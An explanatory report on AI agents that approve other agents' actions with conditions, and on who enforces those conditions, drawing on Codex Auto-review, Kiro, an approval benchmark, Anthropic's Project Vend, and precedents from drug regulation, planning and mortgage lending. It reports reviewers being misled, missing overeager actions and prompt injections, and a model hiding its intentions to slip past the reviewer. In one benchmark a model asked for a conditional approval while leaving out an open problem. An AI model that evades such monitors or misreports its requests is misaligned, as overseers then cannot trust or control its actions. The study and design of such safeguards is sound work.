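# Conditional approvals by AI agents and who enforces the conditions afterward

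## What a conditional approval is and where AI agents give them

A conditional approval permits an act only if stated conditions are met before, during or after it. A bank may lend on condition that the borrower insures the house, and a planning authority may let a developer build on condition that the developer also lays a drain. Software agents built on large language models now give approvals too, deciding whether another agent may run a command, edit a file or merge a code change, often with no person watching. When such an agent attaches a condition, a person or a program has to check afterward that it was met, and it is easy to build a system that lacks this check.

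Every conditional approval has an approver and a requester, and some also have an enforcer. The approver grants the request, and may be an agent, a person or an ordinary program. The requester asks for the approval and carries out the act. The enforcer checks whether a condition holds and must have the power to stop, reverse or penalise the act if it does not. An approver can also be the enforcer if it controls the bank account as well as the decision, but often it controls only the decision.

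### Three kinds of condition

Suppose a company's purchasing agent wants to pay a supplier $40,000 in advance and asks the company's finance agent for permission. The finance agent approves on three conditions. Someone must verify the supplier's bank account before the payment, the company's reserve account must stay above $100,000 until the payment settles, and the purchasing agent must file a delivery receipt within 14 days.

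Verifying the bank account is a prior condition, meaning it must be met before the approved act happens. Prior conditions are the easiest to enforce because whoever controls the transfer can withhold the money until the account is verified.

The reserve balance is a continuing condition, which must stay true for as long as the approval is in use, so checking it once is not enough. The reserve might be $130,000 when the purchasing agent sends the payment in the morning, and payroll might reduce it to $95,000 at noon while the transfer is still pending. The condition would then have failed, even though nobody had changed the advance.

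The delivery receipt is a follow-up condition, a duty that falls due after the act. By day 14 the supplier already has the $40,000, so the finance agent can't withhold it and needs other leverage, such as refusing the next advance the purchasing agent asks for. The finance agent could pay only on delivery, which would make the receipt a prior condition, but then the payment would no longer be an advance. If there is no receipt by the end of day 14, the condition has lapsed, meaning that it came due and went unmet, whether or not anybody noticed.

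Conditions are easily confused with limits on scope, such as "only this file" or "no more than $40,000", which define the acts an approval covers. A purchasing agent that sends $45,000 under a $40,000 limit, or pays a different supplier, has acted without approval rather than broken a condition. The difference matters in practice because a program can usually enforce a limit on scope just by comparing the act with the wording of the approval. *Permissions*, part of the documentation for Amazon's coding tool Kiro, describes rules that let the agent write files only under a project's source folder, or run any command of the package manager npm except those that begin with `npm publish`. Kiro also splits compound commands and checks each piece, so that permission to run tests does not also permit a second command that contacts an attacker's server.

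A payment order doesn't include the reserve balance, so a program has to check that condition elsewhere. It also has to check the receipt later.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

An agent, for present purposes, is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. The model itself only produces text. When it is time to act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs: send a payment, $40,000, to this account. The software around the model, known as the harness, reads the tool call, runs it, and feeds the result back as the model's next input. The harness also stores the agent's state, and it pauses and resumes the work. One input together with the model's response or tool call makes a turn. (OpenAI uses "turn" for a longer stretch of work, which can contain dozens of tool calls.)

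A model cannot stop a payment just by disapproving of it, because the harness, or some system behind it, runs or refuses the call. The model also works in each turn from whatever the harness supplies. If the duty to file a receipt is missing from the input on day 14, and the model has no tool call that would retrieve it, the agent cannot take that duty into account.

### Agents as approvers

The best public figures on agents as approvers come from coding tools, so they cover commands and file edits on developers' machines rather than payments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. By default, it has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask to go beyond these limits.

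Until April 2026 those requests went to the user, unless the user had switched to a mode with no restrictions. Users got tired of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had given standing permission to every command beginning with the word "python", which allows nearly anything. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its approvals and sandbox switched off.

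Auto-review, which OpenAI released that month, puts a second Codex agent in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, lists what sends a request to this reviewer:

- shell commands that ask for wider permissions
- network requests that the sandbox has blocked
- edits outside the permitted folders
- calls to connected apps that require approval
- browser visits to a new website

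The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps in the context, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the request and gives a rationale.

After a denial, the main agent receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. It may not use a workaround to pursue the same outcome. Codex interrupts the work after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

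Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

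The reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated requests in a sample of Codex traffic from March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with requests that users had already approved, and they acknowledge that some users approve requests without understanding them. The high score therefore shows that the reviewer seldom gets in users' way, but it doesn't establish that all those requests should have been approved.

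The recall figures, which measure the share of cases the reviewer denied out of those it should have denied, are more useful for that. OpenAI measured recall on partly synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent transfers data the user did not mean to share, weakens security or does something irreversible. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections (attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads) in which the attacker tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. The reviewer scored 96.1% on a hard set of longer runs, where rejecting any single action counted as a catch.

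The overeagerness result matters most for conditional approvals, because a requester who skips the bank verification is more likely to be in a hurry to finish than under attack. Nearly one overeager action in ten got past the reviewer. That reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at spotting risk and reading the user's intent, so a reviewer built on a current model would probably miss fewer of these actions.

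OpenAI's human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees. It also does not offer Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. The reviewer assesses a proposed action when the agent asks to cross the boundary. That may be the right time to check a prior condition, but it is too early to check the reserve balance or the receipt, which can't be checked until two weeks later.

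Amazon took a similar step in November. Giri and Raina (2026) begin *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* with the same fatigue. Over one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of tool calls led Kiro to ask the user first, and the user said yes 97.1% of the time. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned approvals off from the start. With "Approve for me" on, Kiro still applies the user's fixed rules first, and a language model judges only the actions that no rule covers. The model approves actions it finds safe, blocks those it finds unsafe, and passes doubtful ones to the user. If the model blocks something in three successive steps, Kiro hands the decision back to the user and gives its reason.

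In a week of internal use, fixed rules decided around 70% of actions and the model reviewed around 30%. Kiro handled roughly 97% of the reviewed actions without asking anyone, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The median review took less than a second. These figures show how much friction the reviewer removes, but Giri and Raina report no recall figures, so the number of unsafe actions it lets through is unknown.

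AI reviewers also approve some code changes at Meta and in the open-source project PyTorch, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a paid service for questions with bounded answers. The service returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a fixed list, or a score against a rubric. Early customers include the monitoring company Datadog and the document company Box, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Datadog uses the service to score the risk of commands that agents write. Box uses it to route business documents, sending the less certain cases to human reviewers.

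### Where a condition would go

Codex's reviewer can approve or deny an action, and Kiro's can approve, block or ask the user, but neither can approve an action on a condition. When Kiro asks the user after repeated blocks, the user can allow the action once, deny it once, or create a rule that allows or denies such actions in future, so the user can't approve conditionally either. Codex lets a user overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action in the same context, and the retry still goes through review. These restrictions limit the scope of the permission rather than attach a condition to it.

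A reviewer restricted to these answers can still impose a prior condition by refusing until it is met. If the finance agent replies "no, not until someone has verified the account", the purchasing agent can get the account verified and ask again, and the finance agent sees the new evidence before any money moves. Codex's denials work much like this, and Trębacz and colleagues report that in more than half of cases the main agent went on to find an acceptable solution. This method doesn't work for the reserve or the receipt, because those conditions apply after approval.

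*Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists four fields in the record of a Codex review: a status (in progress, approved, denied or aborted), a risk level, an estimate of how far the user authorised the action, and a free-text rationale. There is no field for a condition, a deadline or the name of an enforcer. The rationale is the only place where a reviewer could write "fine, as long as the agent restores the setting afterward". OpenAI documents that Codex returns the rationale for a denial to the main agent. For an approval, OpenAI documents only that execution continues.

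If the supplier advance goes through a system like this, the finance agent returns "approved" and explains in two sentences that the approval depends on the bank account, the reserve and the receipt. The payment tool acts only on the word "approved", so it sends the $40,000, possibly to an account nobody verified. The explanation is logged, but nothing enforces the conditions.

Another part of the system can check whether a condition is met. A payment program can refuse to release money to an unverified account, a treasury program can monitor the reserve, and a person in accounts can keep the receipt on a list with a due date. Somebody has to build each of these checks and connect it to the approval. Logs alone are not enough. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes exporting approval decisions and tool results to the company's security systems, where an AI triage agent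 consults them after an alert that Codex did something unusual. That arrangement suits an agent that does something it shouldn't, but a purchasing agent that never files its receipt takes no unusual action to set off the alert.

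## How often conditions go unmet in regulation, planning and lending

Conditional approvals may become loopholes if the requester gets the benefit straight away and everyone then forgets the condition. AI agents haven't been giving approvals for long enough to test this, but drug regulators, local councils and mortgage buyers have attached conditions to theirs for decades, with mixed results. Inspectors found that about one in eight approvals under one US scheme for approving drugs early had an overdue trial. English housebuilders delivered only about half of the wildlife features that their permits required.

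### Drugs on sale before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires evidence that a drug helps patients before a company may sell it. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. The trial is a follow-up condition with an agreed timetable. The FDA both grants the approval and enforces the condition, since it can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

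In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA's main drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, and the most delayed was nearly twelve years late.

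Those 35 are 34% of the approvals with unfinished trials but under 13% of all approvals. Neither figure is a true lapse rate, because many of the unfinished trials weren't due yet and the count leaves out any trial that finished late but before 2022.

Drugs could stay on the market after their trial deadlines passed. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of accelerated approvals, with half of those withdrawals since January 2021 and roughly 18 in the first 29 years. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of that spending probably came before the deadlines passed, so not all of it resulted from the delays, but it shows how much a company can earn while its condition is unmet.

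Some companies were late without trying to avoid their obligations. BioPharma Dive reported that changes in the standard of care and in drug ownership were among the biggest causes of delay. A new standard treatment can make the planned comparison obsolete halfway through a trial. Selling a drug before its trial is complete can also make recruitment harder, because patients can get the drug without joining a trial that might give them a placebo.

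In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. When the FDA uses this power, part of a follow-up condition becomes a prior condition: the results still arrive after approval, but the company can't wait until then to start recruiting patients. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that FDA cancer officials had already been advising companies to use designs that can show clinical benefit early, rather than wait for approval before starting a second trial.

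The 2022 count predates the law, so it can't show whether the law has reduced delays. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025) examined 24 drugs and found problems with the FDA's handling of three. Two of the three are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial of the third is running late. Pharmacy Times (2025) quotes the inspector general's view that the confirmatory trial, the FDA's main safeguard, "has been limited in execution", and that the agency has trouble withdrawing drugs that fail to confirm a benefit. The inspector general asked the FDA to write clearer guidelines on when its internal accelerated-approval council should give its views, and to keep better records of meetings with companies. The FDA agreed only to keep better records.

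The FDA keeps good track of whether a trial is late. It classes a required study as "delayed" when the study is behind its original schedule, so agreeing on a later date doesn't normally remove the label. Enforcement is weaker. The FDA has been slow to withdraw approval because doing so is such a drastic penalty, for patients as well as for the company.

### Wildlife features on English housing estates

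When an English council gives a builder permission to put up houses, it attaches legally binding conditions, which its planning enforcement team is responsible for enforcing. Some conditions require features for wildlife, such as bat boxes, native hedges or gaps in fences for hedgehogs.

*Lost Nature* (Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite, 2024), a study led by the University of Sheffield's planning school, compared what builders had delivered with the plans for 42 completed developments in five council areas, 5,935 houses in all. Between June and August 2024 the researchers walked every street and public space on these estates, and two people visited 38 of the 42. They counted trees and boxes individually, and scored each planned hedge, meadow or pond as present or absent. A dead tree counted as zero and a sickly one as a half. They left out private gardens, where the homeowner might have removed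 a tree, and any feature they couldn't see well enough to judge.

The main counts were:

| Feature | Required | Present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Native hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Hedgehog gaps (by estate) | 12 | 2 | 17% |
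| Shelters for hibernating reptiles and amphibians | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, 53% of the required features were in place, but trees made up about three quarters of everything the researchers counted. Without trees, the figure falls to 34%.

Builders had installed only 32% of the bat and bird boxes that were meant to go inside the walls of houses. Chapman and colleagues think this is most likely because the boxes often appear on separate plans from the ones used for construction, so the bricklayer never learns that a box should go in. The finance agent's conditions were missed in much the same way, because it wrote them in a rationale that the payment tool doesn't read. Only 10% of the boxes meant for trees had been installed. Ecological consultants often install these, and the researchers suspect that nobody contacts the consultants again once the houses are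 finished.

Builders put in other features that later deteriorated. Contractors were mowing some wildflower meadows every fortnight like ordinary lawns, which reduces the number of species. Most landscape plans require dead trees to be replaced during an estate's first five years, but on most sites the contractors had either left them standing or removed them without planting new ones. An inspection on the day the builder finished would have missed these problems.

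When conditions went unmet, usually nothing happened. Most enforcement teams have only enough staff to respond to complaints from the public, and councils cut their spending on planning by 43% between 2010 and 2021. Few enforcement officers are trained to tell seed mixes apart. Maidstone council is an exception, employing an officer who visits sites, checks the planting and can serve a formal notice on a builder that has broken a condition. After two years in the job, he was starting his first prosecutions, over dozens of dead trees that developers had not replaced when he asked. Chapman and colleagues expect his presence to deter other builders, which is plausible, but they have no before-and-after figures for Maidstone.

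The campaign group Wild Justice paid for the survey, and the researchers picked councils partly because they had put the necessary documents online. The 42 estates are not a random sample of English housing, and large national builders are over-represented. The over-representation may not have skewed the overall average much, because average compliance was between 51% and 56% for every type of builder, though individual estates ranged from 0% to 95%. The researchers measured only whether builders had followed the plan, so an estate with an unambitious plan could score well.

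The planning profession took the findings as a warning about enforcement. The Royal Town Planning Institute published a summary of the research, and Specification Online's *Half of required nature enhancement features missing in new builds* (2025) reported that it raised urgent concerns about monitoring. Builders have been more positive. Kenny Duncan of the housebuilder Crest Nicholson told a committee of the UK Parliament in May 2025 that the industry had been delivering biodiversity improvements under national policy for about ten years, and he gave a development near Swindon as an example. The survey also found several good estates, so one more doesn't contradict its findings or explain the missing boxes elsewhere.

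Since 2024 most new developments have also had to show a 10% gain in biodiversity, calculated with a standard formula, but this will not necessarily close the gap. Sarah Postlethwaite, a council ecologist and co-author of the survey, told MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that builders must secure "significant" gains for 30 years, but that nobody has to monitor the rest and the meaning of "significant" is disputed. The committee later warned of severe skills shortages in ecology and planning. In March 2026 the government rejected several of its recommendations, according to Specification Online's *Planning reforms have “numerous safeguards”, Government insists* (2026).

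### Conditions on automated mortgage approvals

The closest precedent for an AI approver is Desktop Underwriter, a program that Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, has run since the 1990s. It evaluates a substantial majority of the single-family loans the company buys, according to Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*. The lender enters the borrower's details, and the program returns a recommendation such as "Approve/Eligible". Unlike the Codex reviewer, it also returns a list of what the lender still has to do for that particular loan (Fannie Mae, *DU Underwriting Findings Report*, 2022).

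Fannie Mae, acting through the program, is the approver here, and the lender is the requester. The lender also makes the first check on its own work. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Approval Conditions, Underwriting Decisions* (2026) requires the lender to confirm, for each loan it selects for review, that every condition on the list was satisfactorily resolved, with documents to support it. The lender must also recheck the application, the borrower's income and assets, the appraisal and the insurance. If the data it gave the program were wrong by more than a permitted margin, it must resubmit the loan with correct data or, if it can't, assess the risk by hand. If the loan was not eligible, the lender must report itself to Fannie Mae.

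Instant answers also make it easier for a requester to keep trying until the answer is yes. Desktop Underwriter flags loans with an unusually high number of resubmissions, because someone may be adjusting the data to find a version that passes. The lender is then expected to look for inconsistencies, but the flag doesn't change the recommendation. Even without a flag, the lender is responsible for the accuracy of the data.

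Obviously a lender that wants to sell a loan is not the ideal judge of whether the loan qualifies. Its confirmation is a self-attestation, the requester's own statement that it has met a condition. Fannie Mae therefore has loans sampled at several points:

- Before closing, the lender reviews a sample of its loans under a written plan, as Fannie Mae's *Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires.
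- After closing, the lender draws another sample at least once a month. Fannie Mae wants part of it chosen at random and part by judgment, with the whole review finished within 90 days of the month in which the lender paid out or acquired the loan.
- After purchase, Fannie Mae draws its own sample. Fannie Mae (2019) describes a statistically valid random selection of new loans, plus others that its reviewers target.

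Fannie Mae (2024) requires lenders to keep a complete file for each loan, including every document behind the underwriting decision, so a lender can't rely on memory to show what it checked when Fannie Mae reviews the loan. Most of these reviews cover loans whose borrowers are still paying, because Fannie Mae draws its random samples shortly after buying the loans, according to its report on repurchases. It can therefore find a bad approval before the borrower defaults, whereas the English councils mostly wait for a complaint.

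When a lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae, it promises that the loan meets Fannie Mae's requirements. If a review finds that the loan didn't meet them, Fannie Mae can demand that the lender buy it back. The lender may then struggle to resell the loan at full price. Sometimes the two sides agree on an alternative to repurchase.

Such a penalty can work even if most loans escape review. Suppose that skipping a check saves a lender $300, and that buying back the loan and reselling it at a loss would cost $40,000. Skipping the check then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.75%, which is $300 divided by $40,000. These figures are invented, and a lender could misjudge the odds, but the calculation shows that deterrence depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught, so even a large fine may do little to deter a builder who expects no inspection.

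Fannie Mae also rewards lenders for better evidence that they did not produce themselves. *DU Validation Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) describes a service in which a lender orders a report on the borrower from an outside vendor. If the report supports the data on an item and the lender follows the program's messages, Fannie Mae gives up its right to enforce some of the lender's promises about that item.

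The repurchase figures don't measure how many of the program's conditions lenders meet. Fannie Mae groups repurchases by type of defect, and a defect may have nothing to do with a condition on the list. Some disputes end without a repurchase, and the totals for past quarters can rise as reviews of loans in default continue. The program therefore has no compliance rate to compare with the other two arrangements, even though its checks are the most thorough of the three.

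### Deadlines, checkers, evidence and leverage

These arrangements differ partly in whether they have a deadline, a named checker, evidence that doesn't depend on the requester, and leverage that the approver keeps after approving.

| | Accelerated approval | Wildlife conditions | Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Agreed date for each trial | Varies with the plan; nobody routinely tracks it | Lender's review ends within 90 days of the month of payout |
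| Named checker | FDA | Council enforcement team, which rarely visits unprompted | Lender first, then Fannie Mae on a sample |
| Independent evidence | Partly: the company runs the trial and the FDA reviews it | Little, unless someone inspects the site | Source documents, sometimes reports from outside vendors |
| Leverage after approval | Withdrawal, which is slow and drastic | Notices and prosecution, seldom used | Repurchase demands |

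The columns in this table aren't comparable enough to rank or to show that each added feature raises compliance. The inspector general measured lateness, the Sheffield-led team measured presence on the ground, and the mortgage column has no compliance figure. The features also tend to occur together, so nobody could tell from these cases whether deadlines matter more than leverage. A wider set of cases, including for instance ethics boards that approve research with conditions, might help, but only if someone had counted the outcomes in a comparable way.

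Legal force alone does not secure compliance in these cases. The English conditions were binding and the councils could prosecute, but builders still left out about half of the features. Conditions are not always ignored, though. Of the 278 accelerated approvals, 174 had no confirmatory trial outstanding in 2022. After subtracting the withdrawals, that suggests around half of all the approvals had survived with their trials complete.

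The differences within the housing survey may be more informative than the differences between the three cases, because the councils, the builders and the law were the same throughout. Builders delivered 71% of the ponds and none of the insect boxes. Some of those ponds are part of an estate's drainage, which the builder needs anyway, and Chapman and colleagues suggest that trees do fairly well because they are visible and make an estate look attractive. An insect box doesn't benefit the builder, and few people would notice if it were missing. The survey did not test this interpretation, but it gives a reasonable first guess about which conditions need the most checking.

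By that reasoning, the delivery receipt in the supplier example is at high risk of never being filed. The purchasing agent's goal is to get the goods, and filing the receipt does nothing toward that goal once the supplier has its $40,000. The check is at least easy, because a program could look for a receipt after every advance the company makes, whereas a council has to send a trained person to walk around each estate.

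## Deciding whether to approve with conditions, wait or refuse

An approver with doubts about a request can refuse it, hold it until a missing fact turns up, or grant it now with a condition. The finance agent should refuse the $40,000 advance if the company has no use for the goods, since no condition would change that. It should hold the request if it doesn't know whether the supplier is a real business but can find out. A condition makes sense when the agent can already say what would make the payment acceptable. Ethics boards and certification bodies regularly face this choice and have rules for it.

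### When an ethics board may attach conditions

An ethics board must approve most research on people funded by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) before the research begins. The board must find, among other things, that the study keeps risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. Under the HHS guidance *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010), the board may approve a study with conditions only if it can make every required finding on the assumption that the researcher will meet those conditions. Otherwise, it must postpone the decision or disapprove the study. The guidance is mostly non-binding, but the office that issued it says it still reflects the office's general thinking.

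Suppose, for example, that a board is worried about bleeding in a study. If it asks the researcher to clarify whether the study will exclude people who have taken aspirin in the past 14 days, it can't approve yet, because the researcher might answer no and the board would then have to judge a riskier study. If it instead tells the researcher to add recent aspirin use to the list of exclusions, it can approve with that condition, because it has already judged the study with those people left out. An administrator with no medical training can check that the new wording is there.

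The finance agent could apply the same rule. If it asks why a supplier needs the money in advance, it should hold the request until it has the answer, because a bad answer should stop the payment. It can make a director's signature on the contract a condition of paying if the signature is all it still needs to approve the payment.

A board can also approve part of a study. If a researcher wants to enrol people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, but gives too little information about the children and pregnant women, the board can let the researcher start with the other adults. That smaller study must be scientifically valid and meet every requirement even if the board never approves the rest. A payment approver could likewise release a $10,000 deposit and hold the other $30,000, but only if the deposit would be worth paying by itself.

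The rule doesn't require the board to estimate how likely the researcher is to comply. For a new study, that estimate is unnecessary because initial approval takes effect only when someone the board has chosen confirms that the researcher has met the prior conditions. Follow-up conditions aren't checked before approval takes effect, so an approver needs another way to decide which of them are safe to attach.

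### Major and minor faults in certification

Certification bodies let a company complete some duties after the decision to certify it. They audit the company's management system, such as its quality control procedures, and issue a certificate if it meets a published standard. The international standard for their own work, ISO/IEC 17021-1, divides the faults they find into major ones, which affect the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor ones, which don't.

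Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017), a national edition identical to the international standard, requires a certification body to verify that the company has corrected any major fault before deciding on a certificate. For a minor fault, the body need only have reviewed and accepted the company's plan to correct it. If it can't verify the correction of a major fault within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification. At the next surveillance audit, it must review what the company did about the earlier faults, so a plan for a minor fault gets a later check. India's accreditation board now uses the same standard, together with a newer one, to assess bodies that certify AI management systems, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

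Not all accreditors like the rule for minor faults. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* records a complaint from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, about a company whose management reviews omitted two required topics. The company had added the topics to its template but wouldn't use the new template until the following year. The certifier called the fault minor and issued the certificate. RvA objected that the certifier had knowingly certified a company that did not meet every requirement. The reply was that the standard's writers meant the decision to be conditional for minor faults, with verification at the next audit.

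RvA's objection applies more strongly to software, because a human customer who sees a certificate can at least ask what the auditors found, while a payment tool makes the payment without checking.

Under the standard, several minor faults that concern the same requirement may also show a systemic failure and so count together as a major fault. An agent that reviews code changes one at a time could easily miss this. It might approve each of twenty changes on a promise to add tests later, and end up with a program that has hardly any tests.

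### Weighing the cost of a lapse

Severity is only part of what matters for a follow-up condition. A serious lapse may be unlikely, or easy to reverse. A simple test takes these into account. The approver should grant now if

b > p(1 − r)L + m

where:

- b is the gain from not waiting
- p is the chance of a lapse
- L is the loss that a lapse would cause
- r is the expected share of the loss recovered, counting the chance that someone notices the lapse
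- m is the cost of checking

The right side is the average cost of granting now, which equals the chance of a lapse times the unrecovered part of the loss, plus the cost of checking. The test assumes waiting would avoid the loss entirely.

Suppose the supplier offers a $500 discount for payment in advance, and a missing delivery receipt would mean the goods never came. (A missing receipt for goods already in the warehouse would cost far less.) The illustrative values are p = 0.1, L = $40,000 and m = $50. If the company expects to recover half of the loss, the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 × $40,000 + $50, or $2,050. That is more than the $500 discount, so the finance agent should wait and pay on delivery. If the company expects to recover 95%, the right side falls to $250 and the agent should grant the advance. The break-even point is a recovery of about 89%.

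The company can recover money only for the missed deliveries it notices. If a bank guarantee would return 95% of the money, but the company notices only half of its missed deliveries, then r is 0.475 and the right side is $2,150, so the guarantee alone doesn't justify the advance. If the company could catch every missed delivery by spending $200 on checking instead of $50, the right side would be $400, and the agent could grant the advance.

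The chance of a lapse is probably the hardest number to estimate, and a requester in a hurry will tend to underestimate it. If the finance agent's conditions lapsed as often as the English wildlife conditions did (p = 0.47), the company would have to recover nearly 98% of the loss for the advance to be worth making. An approver with records of how often its own past conditions lapsed could use that rate instead.

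The test also uses averages, so it is a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company. And it leaves out harm to other people unless the approver includes that harm in L. For example, patients might take a drug that received accelerated approval but turns out not to work.

### How AI approvers make the choice

Codex's reviewer can only approve or deny, but at least one benchmark lets models approve with conditions. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) had three models review 300 invented company projects to buy, connect or build software. Each project went through five or six reviews, which covered areas such as contracts, security and readiness for launch. In each review, the model could let the project proceed, let it proceed with reservations, send it back for rework, suspend it until a prerequisite was in place, or reject it.

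The models received the company's policy as executable rules and the relevant facts in structured form, which makes the task easier than working from an ordinary company's files. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the right decision in all of its 1,694 scored reviews, GPT-5.6 Luna in 98% of its reviews and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in 95%. Luna and DeepSeek each let through one project they should have stopped.

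To approve despite an open problem, a model could request a conditional approval through a tool. The program behind the tool granted the request only if the policy allowed someone to accept every open problem and the model had a current mandate for that review. The problem and the required fix then stayed in the review record. The models used this option very differently:

| Model | Requests | Requests rejected | Conditional approvals used in 391 comparable reviews |
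|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 864 | 466 (54%) | 391 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 394 | 40 (10%) | 347 (89%) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 216 | 14 (6%) | 201 (51%) |

The last column covers reviews in which the policy allowed all three models to approve with conditions but didn't require it, so none of the three rates is wrong. But on the same projects, a company that used Gemini would have had nearly twice as many conditional approvals to follow up as one that used DeepSeek. By choosing a model, the company would also have decided how often to approve with conditions, probably without realizing it.

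Gemini also requested many approvals it wasn't entitled to. In one project, it found that a required gateway was missing and that the system was too slow, then requested conditional approval twice. One request omitted an open problem, and the other included a problem that the policy didn't allow anyone to accept. After the tool rejected both, Gemini correctly sent the design back for rework. This is a good argument for enforcing the eligibility rule in a program, where a model's tendency to approve can't override it.

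The program was much less strict about the conditions themselves, checking only that the model had written something in the condition field. In a project called Falcon, Gemini found that the runbook, the manual for operating the system, was still a draft, and approved on condition that someone approve the runbook before launch. That condition is sensible, but Canale did not assess the quality of the conditions in general.

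Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop for the company's staff. Staff had talked the model into unwise discounts during the first phase, so Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, and required its approval for all financial decisions. Cash denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many.

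Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash, the shop's chief executive, also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue altogether. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. Some of the lenient requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove bad judgment. One likely problem is that Cash and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. The models used, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, are well behind today's, so the exact approval rate may not hold for current ones.

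A different change helped more. Anthropic made the shopkeeper wait to answer requests for new products until it had looked up prices and delivery times. Previously, it had tended to reply immediately with a low price and an optimistic date.

Neither study shows whether anyone later met the conditions. Canale's simulation ends with the Falcon runbook still in draft, and Anthropic counts grants and denials but doesn't report any conditions attached to them. A high rate of conditional approval could mean that a model reviews requests carefully, or that it approves every request and adds conditions as a formality.

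Close calls are a particular worry because small changes in the surrounding material can change the decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models borderline refund and insurance requests along with three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of policies. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its cooperative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were labeled "deny" and in all six when they were labeled "approve".

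Yao and colleagues did not test conditional approvals, because the models could only approve or deny. But their result suggests how conditional approvals could loosen later decisions. If a company files each one as "approve" and drops the condition, an agent that looks up past cases will see a record more lenient than the actual decisions.

### Finding out instead of attaching a condition

Some conditions, such as "Fine, as long as this deletes only temporary files", depend on a fact that the approver could have checked beforehand. If checking takes little time or effort, then b, the gain from not waiting, is close to zero and there is little reason to approve on a guess.

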